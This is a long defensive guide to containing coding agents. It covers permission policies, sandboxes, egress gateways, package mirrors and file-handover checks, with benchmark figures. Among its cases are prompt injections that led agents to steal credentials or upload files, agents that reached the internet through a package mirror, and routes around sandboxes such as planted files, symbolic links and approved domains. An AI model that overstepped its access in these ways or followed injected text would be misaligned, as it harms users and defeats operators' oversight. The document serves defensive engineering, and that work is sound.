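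Four such rules stopped every attack in AgentDojo and in a second test set, InjecAgent. How much the rules hinder an agent's work is less certain, because Ji and colleagues measured that on other tasks. They also reported good results for groups of agents, but they ran those tests without the labels and rules, so the results don't show how much enforcing them would hinder the agents.

The example agent would struggle under the same rules because it reads a stranger's issue and then edits code, which is very close to the pattern that SEAgent blocks. The company could label edits to the agent's own branch as low-sensitivity, which is reasonable once the pipeline gives that branch no special access. This would be better than labelling all issues as trustworthy, which would remove the protection.

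Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent oversteps only when an attacker prompts it. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so if an agent uses a colleague's password to get past an obstacle and nothing untrusted appears on the path, these four rules may not stop it.

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything untrusted. These rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. It later narrows the Slack rule to the right recipient.

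Before new rules take effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows no new calls. Any policy that allows new calls needs approval. Hostile text in an email might cause the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox to a stranger, but the solver would detect that the rule expands the policy.

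In the main test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step gave no protection, so the 1.0 per cent figure reflects how well the model wrote rules. The first set of rules, without updates, had already reduced successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that the rules don't cover attacks on the text an agent produces.

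CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan of tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted text but cannot call tools or change the plan. Each value carries a record that determines how tools may use it, and CaMeL checks this record before a tool call.

The plan can be sound while a value in it is wrong. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked for their daughter to be let in, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL gave access to the wrong person. A build agent could make a similar mistake if it planned to install whichever package version an issue recommended. Repairs would also be hard to plan in advance, since the next step usually depends on what the log contains.

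CaMeL's effect on task completion varies a lot with the task and the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies in force. A similar system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to 8. According to the paper, TypeGuard's developers found that many of the tasks needed data flows "that no secure policy would admit". Explicitly endorsing particular data as safe to use recovered the lost tasks, with a measured reduction in security.

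### Withdrawing access when a step ends

Permissions that were right at the start of a task can become too broad before it ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay" and notes that a call may be valid as a task's first step but not as its fiftieth. An expiry time is a crude remedy, because a token can outlast the work it was issued for or expire partway through it.

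Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a more precise method on coding tasks. The system, PORTICO, works from a written contract for each task. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it into a second:

1. At the start, the agent can use the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. The agent asks for the second file. The contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle for it.
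3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The agent must not be able to fake the signal to withdraw its access. PORTICO ignores the agent's claim that the tests have passed and relies on tests that PORTICO launched itself.

In ten runs, PORTICO blocked every attempt to reuse access after a step had ended. An otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. Both systems completed every task, which suggests that revocation did not hinder task completion in those runs.

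In a set of tasks that often needed extra access, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 under a fixed list of allowed tools. With only the starting permissions and no way to ask for more, they completed 21 per cent. PORTICO recorded no violations of the contracts, but Santos-Grueiro mostly scored the agents against the same contracts that PORTICO enforced. The result shows that PORTICO applied the contracts correctly, but the test would not have detected a bad contract.

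Stopping an entire task is harder than withdrawing access to one file. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has placed a job in another service's queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but the other service has already accepted the job and can still carry it out.

In one proposed solution, when the operator withdraws the agent's authority, every service that could produce a protected effect installs a barrier. The service then refuses later actions that depend on that authority and accounts for those it accepted earlier. If a service can't show that it has done this, the operator gets the result "indeterminate" instead of a false assurance that everything has stopped. In a small set of tests, cancellation alone let a late action through, while withdrawal combined with barriers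 blocked it.

The example agent could leave a pipeline running after its own process has stopped. Its shutdown procedure should therefore stop any pipelines it has started, cancel any jobs it has scheduled and revoke any tokens derived from its own.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

An autonomous agent is useful because it can work out what a task requires. If someone has to predict every file and command it will need, they might as well write an ordinary script. PORTICO's 21 per cent supports this objection, and so does a comparison in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with a simple built-in defence, 62.5 per cent with that defence plus a policy based on the origin of data, and 33.2 per cent with a stricter policy on information flow.

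Those losses come from detailed rules about individual files and values. Coarser limits, such as removing the production token and blocking access to the other private repositories, should cause much smaller losses. A team can start with these limits and add detailed rules only where the possible damage justifies the lost work.

People don't have to write every rule in advance. A model wrote Progent's task rules, and only 6 per cent of its updates on AgentDojo would have widened the agent's access. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes a similar system, in which a model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's intent, the workflow's instructions, the tools' descriptions and the environment. A fixed checker keeps these permissions within what the user authorised. The model can still draft poor rules within that limit.

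Even 6 per cent is awkward for an agent that runs unattended, because nobody is there to approve the change. Approving every expansion automatically gives up Progent's main guarantee. Asking a person too often causes what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. The remaining options are to refuse the request or to decide beforehand what extra access the agent may ask for, as in PORTICO's contracts.

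Deciding beforehand is practical for the example agent because it does the same kind of work every time. The company can review refused requests each week and add the access that legitimate repairs turned out to need. The objection is stronger for a general coding agent that gets a different kind of task every hour. A team using one may have to choose between broader access and more unfinished work.

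The measured drawbacks of these limits could also change with better models. Progent's main results come from GPT-4o and SecureClaw's from GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Newer agents may complete more work within the same limits, but may also be better at finding gaps in them.

Rules about tool calls also give less control when a call runs code. Progent could allow only the command that runs the tests, but it still couldn't control which files those tests read, and the agent may have written the tests. The operating system therefore has to limit the running program as well.

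## How does a sandbox contain the code an agent runs?

To read a disk or contact another computer, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox either makes the kernel block some of these requests or sends them to a separate kernel that has access to less.

Suppose the example agent runs the project's tests on a Linux machine, and one test tries to open a file that belongs to another project:

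1. The test makes the system call for opening a file and gives the kernel the file's path.
2. A filter called seccomp checks which system call this is. Almost every program opens files, so the filter lets the call continue. It would stop a rarer request, such as one to load new code into the kernel.
3. The kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions. These allow access, because the same account owns both projects.
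4. The kernel checks the rules of Landlock, a Linux feature that can restrict a program to listed folders and network ports. The other project's folder is not on the list.
5. The kernel returns an error, and the test never receives the file's contents.

The kernel can block network connections in a similar way. Landlock can block them by port number, or the sandbox can put the program in a network namespace. This gives the program a private view of the network, which may have no route to the outside.

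These checks apply regardless of what the model wrote or intended, and they also apply to any other program that the test starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, for example, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that launched them. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of notes on Codex's code, describes a flag that a sandboxed process can't remove and that stops it from gaining extra privileges by starting a more powerful program.

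### How much the sandbox shares with the host

Landlock and seccomp are process restrictions, which remove some of a program's access but leave it running on the host's own kernel. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a software build needs many of them. A flaw in the code behind any permitted call could give the program control of the kernel that confines it.

Containers use the host's kernel too, but they give programs their own file system, process list and network. A developer's keys are safer mainly because nobody copied them into the container, so no rule has to block access to them. A container doesn't necessarily protect against a kernel flaw better than careful process restrictions, which may permit fewer system calls.

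gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in a kernel written in the programming language Go, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor's kernel gains control of a restricted program on the host, and usually needs another flaw to get further. The drawback is that build tools may run more slowly or fail, as Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, point out.

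A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware helps keep it separate from the host. Firecracker creates small virtual machines, called microVMs, that leave out most of a normal computer's devices. Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM is still inside the microVM, but it could reach the host through a flaw in the software that runs the microVM or through a project folder that the user may have shared. Docker, which sells agent sandboxes of this kind, therefore goes too far when it says there is "no path back to the host".

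Separate hardware removes the shared processor and kernel but leaves the network. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a package service, and putting each agent on its own computer would not have stopped them if those computers could use the same service.

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. Its runtime confines a program by giving it a block of memory and only the functions that the host chooses to offer. If the host offers no function for opening files, the program can't open them. This works well for a small plug-in or a data-processing script but badly for repairing builds, because compilers, package managers and test suites need to start other programs and make ordinary system calls. A repair tested in WebAssembly might also fail in the normal build.

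| Kind | What it shares with the host | Trusted computing base | Start-up time | What one flaw in the shared layer could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any folders the rules allow | Host kernel and the program that sets the rules | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | The whole machine |
| Container | The kernel | Host kernel and container software | About 300 ms for Docker | The whole machine |
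| gVisor | Part of the kernel, behind a second one | gVisor, container software and host kernel | About 200 ms | A restricted host program if the flaw is in gVisor, the whole machine if it is in the host kernel |
| MicroVM | The processor and the software that runs virtual machines | That software, the host kernel and the processor | About 100 ms for Firecracker | The host and every other microVM on it |
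| Separate hardware | The network and management systems | Firmware, network equipment and management systems | Minutes, or none if already running | Other machines that rely on the same systems |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs it | The runtime, the functions it offers and the host kernel | Often under 1 ms once compiled | Everything that process can reach |

A single flaw can compromise the whole host whether the sandbox is a container or a microVM. The two differ mainly in how much code the sandboxed program can attack. A container exposes much of the host's kernel, while a microVM exposes a few simple virtual devices and the layer beneath them.

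The start-up times for the first four kinds come from a comparison by Wang and Zheng, who describe measurements only for Sandlock and Docker. The other two times are rougher, but they suggest that stronger isolation doesn't have to mean a slower start. However, a microVM needs a processor and host that support virtualisation, which not every rented machine offers.

### Sandlock

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a sandbox for agents on a developer's Linux machine. It needs no administrator rights or container image, and it starts fast enough to run each command in its own sandbox. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock.

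Its threat model assumes that the code in the sandbox may come from an attacker or process an attacker's data. This covers installation scripts, downloaded files, the output of tools and commands that a model has generated. It trusts the host kernel, Sandlock's supervisor (a program that runs outside the sandbox) and the agent software that uses Sandlock. It leaves out:

- flaws in the kernel
- side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing
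- local attackers who already have special privileges
- deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources

Sandlock splits its rules by when it can decide them. Some are known before a command starts, such as which folders it may read, and Sandlock gives these to Landlock and seccomp. Others depend on what the program does. If a rule names particular hosts, for example, a connection works like this:

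1. The program asks the kernel to connect to an address.
2. Seccomp pauses the request and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory and checks the copy against the list of permitted destinations.
4. If the address is permitted, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its copy. Otherwise, the program gets an error.

Without the copy, another part of the program running at the same time could change the address after the supervisor checked it but before the original request continued. Where Sandlock can't avoid such a race, it denies the request. It also won't run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, instead of quietly applying weaker rules.

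The agent software can tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests may not, so the software can withdraw that access when the tests begin. Wang and Zheng warn against blocking commands by name, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version.

Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different access. One stage might read private data without a network connection, while another uses the network but can't open the data. This enforces a separation that breaks Willison's lethal trifecta. However, Sandlock doesn't check what one stage passes to the next, and whoever sets up the stages has to divide the task sensibly.

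The measured overhead is small:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Writes to the Redis database, per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Network round trip when rules name hosts | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

If an agent ran 300 commands and started a new sandbox for each, Sandlock would add about 1.5 seconds and Docker about 80. But a team can start one container and run all 300 commands in it, which cuts Docker's total start-up time to a fraction of a second. Sandlock's speed matters most when each command needs different limits.

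The database test used Sandlock's default rules, most of which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes until someone accepts them, which by default sends many file operations through the supervisor. Wang and Zheng did not measure how much this slows a build that opens thousands of files.

Sandlock's rules worked as configured in all ten checks. For instance, Sandlock blocked a connection to an unlisted host and allowed one to a listed host. However, nobody in the study tried to defeat the rules. The memory limit is weaker than a container's, because Sandlock counts the memory that programs request through certain system calls and can miss other growth. Wang and Zheng consider the limit good enough for buggy code but not for an attacker who wants to exhaust the machine's memory.

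### What the commercial agents do by default

Codex sandboxes local commands by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a recommended mode that sandboxes any command that can work within the sandbox's limits. Users have to turn on the sandbox in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, and in Copilot's command-line tool, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* listed Visual Studio Code's sandbox as off by default in August 2026.

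| Product | Sandbox on at first? | Default network access in the sandbox | Default file access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (June 2026) | Yes | None | Changes only in the workspace, and none to the project's Git folder |
| Claude Code (October 2026) | No | None until someone or something approves a domain | Reads most of the computer; changes only the working folder and a temporary one |
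| Cursor (November 2026) | Yes, in the recommended mode | A long list of sites, including package registries, GitHub and Google | Reads outside the workspace; changes files in the workspace and temporary folders |
| Copilot command line (November 2026) | No | The internet, but not the local network | Reads the project and selected system folders; changes the working folder, Git data, temporary folders and some caches |

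These defaults protect against different things. Copilot's sandbox keeps most of the home directory unreadable but allows internet access. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless the user blocks access, but it restricts where commands can send them. Visual Studio Code's sandbox, once turned on, also allows outgoing connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

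The automated check that replaced most approvals in Claude Code in August is separate from the sandbox, which is off by default. A user who keeps the default settings therefore depends on a model's judgement of each command, with no operating-system limit to contain a harmful command that the model allows.

Even an enabled sandbox may not cover every command. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a software package is missing, it runs commands without one unless the user has changed this default. Like Claude Code, the coding agent Kilo leaves its sandbox off by default, but once someone turns it on, Kilo refuses to run a tool it can't confine, as Kilo's *Sandboxing* explains. Kilo's approach is better for unattended work, since nobody is there to notice that the sandbox is missing.

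Most of these products also let the agent ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. A person may decide whether to allow this, or a model may, as in Cursor's recommended mode. In Claude Code's mode that bypasses permission prompts, the rerun needs no approval, so users who turn on the sandbox in that mode may have less protection than they think. A team that runs Claude Code unattended should disable these reruns and set it to exit if the sandbox can't start.

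Agents handle refusals badly if nobody tells them about the sandbox's limits. When Cursor tested its sandbox, agents often repeated a blocked command without requesting different permissions, although Cursor had already added the limits to the shell tool's description. Claude Code includes the blocked host's name in the command's result, which gives the agent something specific to report.

Vendors' hosted agents usually start with more isolation. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The containers have network access while they install software, but lose that access and any configured secrets before the agent begins. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own machine and never asks the user to approve an action there. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, a sandbox for managed agents has no ambient credentials and, by default,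 no external network access.

### Rules inside and outside the harness

Claude Code's harness compares the text of a command with its permission rules before running the command. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the limits hold even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it.

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands in Visual Studio Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because the editor may not recognise every part of a complicated command.

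A harness keeps its settings in files, often under the same account as the agent. A command that edited those files could give the agent more access in the next session. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to them, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. Turning off file isolation removes this protection.

A repository can also weaken the limits, because a project's own Claude Code settings can exempt certain commands from the sandbox unless an administrator or user has made it mandatory. The example agent should take its sandbox settings from a source that neither it nor the repository can change.

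Files that an agent changes can affect the system outside the sandbox after the agent has finished. Zed, a code editor that sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, stops the agent from writing to a project's Git folder because a developer could later run scripts stored there by using a routine Git command in a normal terminal. Copilot allows changes to Git data, which makes it easier for the agent to commit its work, but the developer should be more careful with the repository afterwards.

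The harness's own tools may also be outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in file-reading tool from reading it. Local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends that teams that want one boundary around everything run the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar enclosure.

Running the harness in the same enclosure as untrusted code puts the harness's credentials there too. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal Codex's credentials if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox turned off. A proxy like GitHub's would keep the key for calling the model out of the untrusted code's reach.

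For each rule, the team can check whether a process under the agent's account could change the rule or stop the program that applies it. If it could, the team should treat the rule as absent in the assume-compromise test.

### Which sandbox the example agent needs

Process restrictions are often enough for a developer who watches an agent work on a familiar project. With the right settings, they can prevent accidental deletions in other folders and keep an installation script from reading saved keys. The developer is also more likely to notice if something goes wrong.

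Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws. That was easier to justify when finding a new one took rare skill, but current models can find flaws in software, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service. The example agent runs strangers' packages with nobody watching, and it may now search for kernel flaws itself when it looks for a way around an obstacle.

The company should therefore run each repair in a new microVM and delete it afterwards. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* more broadly advises running agents' code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

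Sandboxing adds little delay or expense. If each sandbox takes 100 milliseconds to start, 60,000 starts a year would add 100 minutes of waiting in total. GitHub offers hosted sandboxes for Copilot, and at its June 2026 prices, a 20-minute run with 8 GiB of memory would cost about six cents. For 5,000 runs a month, the bill would be roughly $290, before any charge for the model.

A microVM can also make some builds easier. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users may exempt them, which gives those commands full access to the machine. Each of Docker's microVMs has a private copy of the Docker software, so a build that needs containers can run inside the microVM.

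Kernel patches don't help against a flaw that a model has just discovered. This weakens the strongest argument for using process restrictions alone, which is that most attacks use known flaws and a company can patch its kernel promptly. If the company's build machines can't run microVMs, gVisor is a reasonable second choice, provided the company first checks that its builds work with it.

A microVM protects only what is outside it. Many build services already start a new virtual machine for each job, which protects the provider and its other customers, but if the production token is inside that machine, the agent can still use it. The company should keep the token, the harness and the session records outside the microVM, and send in only the agent's commands and the files they need.

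Process restrictions are still useful inside the microVM. They can stop the tests from changing the tools the next step relies on, or cut off network access once the packages are installed.

Separate hardware makes sense for tests in which a model deliberately attacks software, because the model may also look for flaws in the shared layer. For build repairs, the company can get much of the same benefit by running the release pipeline on different physical machines from the agent's microVMs. A flaw in the microVM software might then expose other repairs, but would not directly expose the credential used to deploy the company's service.

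## What still passes in and out of the sandbox?

The example agent can't repair a build in a fully isolated sandbox. It needs the failing code, the logs and often a new package, and it has to return a repair. Each of these inputs and outputs crosses its own trust boundary.

| Opening | Intended flow | Unintended flow | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Prompts go out and proposed commands come back | Private data goes to someone else's account with the same provider | Only the harness can call the model, using the company's key |
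| Package mirror | Approved packages come in | Data leaves in requests, or runs leave messages for one another | A read-only mirror with no route to the internet |
| Documentation sites | Manuals come in | Hostile instructions come in, and data leaves in the requested addresses | A saved copy |
| Name lookups | A site's name goes out and its network address comes back | Data leaves inside the names | A gateway that looks up only approved names |
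| Tool servers | Requests go out and results come back | A server uses its wider access on an attacker's behalf | A short list of operations, and a container for each server |
| Shared caches | Earlier builds' files save time | One run plants a file that another run uses | No write access for the agent |
| Mounted folders | Code comes in and edits go out | A link leads outside the folder, or a tool outside runs a planted file | A copy of the repository instead of a shared folder |
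| Pull request | A proposed repair goes out | Hidden code, secrets or harmful links go with it | Fixed checks, then review by a person |

It is safest to remove any opening the company doesn't need. For instance, if the harness runs outside the microVM, the code inside never needs to contact the model, so that opening can be closed. But whatever the code prints still goes to the model's provider as part of the next prompt.

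### Why an approved address can leak data

Most sandboxes control outgoing traffic (egress) with an allowlist of approved destinations. This works well against simple theft. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to steal cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts because the request seemed to come from its user. Blocking unlisted addresses would have kept the credentials from leaving, whether or not Claude recognized the theft.

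An allowlist is weaker against an attacker who can use an approved site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's service. Hostile instructions in a file led it to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy had checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the approved site offers. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

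Any approved site that lets strangers open accounts creates a similar risk. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in its preset for common dependencies, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Codex users can also limit the agent to request methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. But even a request to read a page can carry a little data out in its address.

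A monitored gateway can apply narrower rules. For the example agent, it could work like this:

1. The microVM has no network route except to the gateway.
2. Each run presents its own random token, so one run can't use another's permissions.
3. The gateway decrypts the request and compares the site, the path and the request method with the rules for that run.
4. It looks up the site's network address itself and refuses the request if the address belongs to an internal system.
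5. It forwards the request or refuses it at once with a reason, and records the decision.

Existing systems already do most of this. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox its own token. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway, built for a test of coding agents, that rechecks network addresses. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a gateway with rules for sites, paths and methods. This gateway can switch to stricter rules after set-up, and it closes every connection opened under the old rules before the new ones take effect. Otherwise, a program started during set-up could keep its wider access while the agent worked.

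The gateway in *Avalon-M1* also has an audit mode, which logs what the rules would block without blocking it. A company could run known builds in this mode to find out which addresses the builds need. Rules based on numerical addresses are a poor substitute, because outside services change their addresses, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out.

A gateway that decrypts traffic can see every password in it, so it belongs in the trusted computing base. It also needs careful testing. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products had been dependable but its custom proxy had failed. A company should use an established gateway unless it has a strong reason to write its own.

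The gateway also has to cover everything that runs in the sandbox. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to tool servers or set-up steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. Research offers limited help, as a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only one paper under network egress control.

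### Package mirrors, caches and tool servers

A package mirror is a company's own copy of a public registry. It lets the company choose which versions the agent can install, which reduces the risk from poisoned packages. But it is also a program that handles requests from every run, and OpenAI's agents used one to exchange messages and reach the internet. A mirror for the example agent needs its own limits:

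- Agents can download packages but cannot upload or rename anything.
- The mirror serves only packages it already holds. If it passed unknown names to a public registry, it would also pass on any data hidden in them.
- It has no route to the internet. A separate program that no agent can contact brings in new packages.
- Each run has its own credential, so the log shows who asked for what and the company can cut off one run without stopping the rest.

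OpenAI has since barred high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific workflows. It also enforces network limits both at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, so one faulty service alone should no longer let an agent out.

Documentation can work the same way. If the company keeps a copy of the manuals its developers use, the agent's requests for them stay inside the company, though the copied text is still untrusted.

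Shared caches connect runs that should be separate, because one run can change files that a later run loads. GitHub recommends a fresh virtual machine for each run of its cloud agent, but this gives less protection if the new machine starts by loading those files. The example agent could start without a cache, or read one that only builds of the main branch can write to.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* accepts either one-use environments or regular rebuilding, such as once a week. Weekly rebuilding would be far too infrequent for the example agent. At 5,000 runs a month, a single machine would host more than 1,100 runs between rebuilds, and secrets or planted files left by any of them could affect later runs.

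Tool servers often run outside the sandbox and have their own network access. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, can give an agent internet access even if its sandbox has none. GitHub puts each server in its own container with a separate list of permitted domains. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which the servers hold the credentials, so the agent can make changes only through the operations they offer.

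A trusted tool can still return malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes security checks and then loads a poisoned project description into the prompt. Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before they reach the model. If a result leads the agent to leak data, the log may record only a successful, authorised request.

### Files that become dangerous outside

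Other files besides the scripts in a project's Git folder can do harm outside the sandbox. For example, an editor may start the tasks listed in a project when someone opens the folder. Commey (2026) notes in *Names Are Not Objects* that most of the seven sandbox escapes in a series published in July 2026 happened without breaking the sandbox, because a tool outside it later ran a file that the agent had written.

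The company should therefore treat everything the agent produces as untrusted input, as it does an issue filed by a stranger. NVIDIA advises blocking agents from changing the configuration files of agents and editors, even with the user's approval. That rule is worth adopting, though no list of dangerous files will be complete. Commey uses 26 rules and acknowledges that they cover only the tools known to run such files.

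For the example agent, the handover could work like this:

1. The harness collects a text description of the changes from the microVM and leaves the folder itself behind.
2. It rejects links to other files and any change to pipeline configuration, editor settings or agent instructions.
3. It searches the changes and the pull request's description for secrets, and removes web links to unapproved sites.
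4. A separate program with write access applies the changes to a clean copy of the repository and opens the pull request.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows checks an agent's queued changes in a similar way. It also replaces links to unlisted domains with a placeholder, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

The pull request needs limits too. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own work. GitHub also prevents the person who asked the agent for a pull request from approving it. By default, no pipeline runs on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves the run, because pipelines may hold secrets. The example company's test pipeline has no secrets, so it can start automatically if its machine is as isolated as the agent's.

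Filters can't determine whether ordinary code is safe. If the agent edits a test or a build script, that code will run the next time a developer builds the project. Commey concludes that only a review of the change can catch a problem. A reviewer who downloads the branch and runs its tests on a laptop gives the code all of the laptop's ambient authority. Running those tests in a sandbox is safer.

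### The gap between checking a name and using a file

Rules about protected files usually refer to them by name, but a name can lead to an unexpected file. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another, so a request for a harmless-looking file might open a file of passwords. Checking where the link leads before allowing the request helps, but something could change the link after the check and before the file opens, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Sandlock closes a similar gap for network connections.

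Coding agents make the problem worse because hostile text can lead them to create misleading links. Commey cites a case in which six coding assistants wrote through a link to a file outside the project. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so a user who thought they were approving a change to one file was approving a change to another.

Commey built a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) to close such gaps. It authorises the actual object an action will affect, such as a file, and checks that the action uses that same object:

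1. The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell. It can't read the project, start programs or use the network itself, and has to send signed requests to a broker.
2. The broker follows any links and records the identity number that the operating system gives the real file.
3. It applies its rules to that file and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. The person sees the real file's name. An approval covers one use of that request on that file and expires after ten minutes.
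5. The broker opens the file without following any new links, and checks that the identity number still matches.

Programs that the broker starts run in a second sandbox built from the same rules. An approval for a Git commit also covers the exact changes waiting in the repository, so the agent can't add anything after the person has agreed.

The tests used 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of ten publicly disclosed incidents. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely.

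| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for a person | Ordinary operations completed (of 46) | Longer workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list and a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC without the agent's cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox imitates those in commercial coding agents. It failed against all eight attacks that left a file for an outside tool to run, while ZTAC blocked three of these and held the other five. Eleven of the 74 attacks target request authentication and approvals, features the simpler set-ups lack, so the totals favour ZTAC somewhat. Of the other 63 attacks, 45 still succeeded against the command sandbox and two against ZTAC.

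Both attacks that got past ZTAC disguised a secret in traffic to an approved address. Scanning for recognisable passwords won't reliably stop this. Commey suggests either tracking private data from the moment the agent reads it to any outgoing request, or never giving one cell both private data and a way to send it out. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, takes the tracking approach and sends all input and output through channels it can monitor.

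ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request, and between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds to each program measured. A bigger problem than the delay is that one workflow failed because ZTAC blocks programs from starting other programs, which almost every build needs to do. The prototype also runs only on macOS, and moving its second sandbox to Linux would require a different mechanism.

When ZTAC holds a request for review, an unattended agent has nobody to approve it. In the test of ordinary operations, a simulated reviewer approved all eight held requests. If each belonged to a different operation, refusing them all would reduce the number of completed operations from 43 to 35.

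The security results come from one small Python project, and Commey designed both ZTAC and the attacks. While preparing the tests, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which were gaps between a name and an object. This is good evidence that such gaps are hard to eliminate, even for someone looking for them, and others may remain.

Without adopting ZTAC, the example company can avoid much of the problem by copying the repository into a microVM and sharing no folders. A misleading link inside the microVM then cannot reach private files on the host. The problem remains wherever the harness reads files from the microVM, so the harness should reject links there and work on its own copy of the files it has checked.

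### No network, a mirror or the open internet

How much access the example agent should have depends partly on which repairs it would otherwise miss.

| Access during a repair | What the agent can do | What it loses | Where stolen data could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Repair code, tests and settings with the packages already installed | New packages and online documentation | Into its output |
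| Mirror only | Install approved packages as well | Unapproved packages and online documentation | Into its output, or through a flaw in the mirror |
| Open internet | Fetch anything the build needs | Nothing | Anywhere |

If the example agent worked offline, as Codex's cloud agents do by default, it could still change the version number of a withdrawn package, but it couldn't install the replacement to test the repair. It would have to open a pull request and wait for the test pipeline, which could get packages from the mirror, to test each version it tried.

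Davidovich and colleagues measured the effect of restrictions on 12 coding agents, using 89 programming tasks. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks, about 40 per cent, needed the network, so cutting it off would put those tasks at risk. They instead allowed access to 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. This limit alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent files for the others from approved sites.

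The strictest setting also made system files read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Removing administrator rights alone reduced it to 66.9 per cent, so adding the network list, the file limits and some further restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points. The example agent might lose more, because a mirror holds less material than the 205 domains offer.

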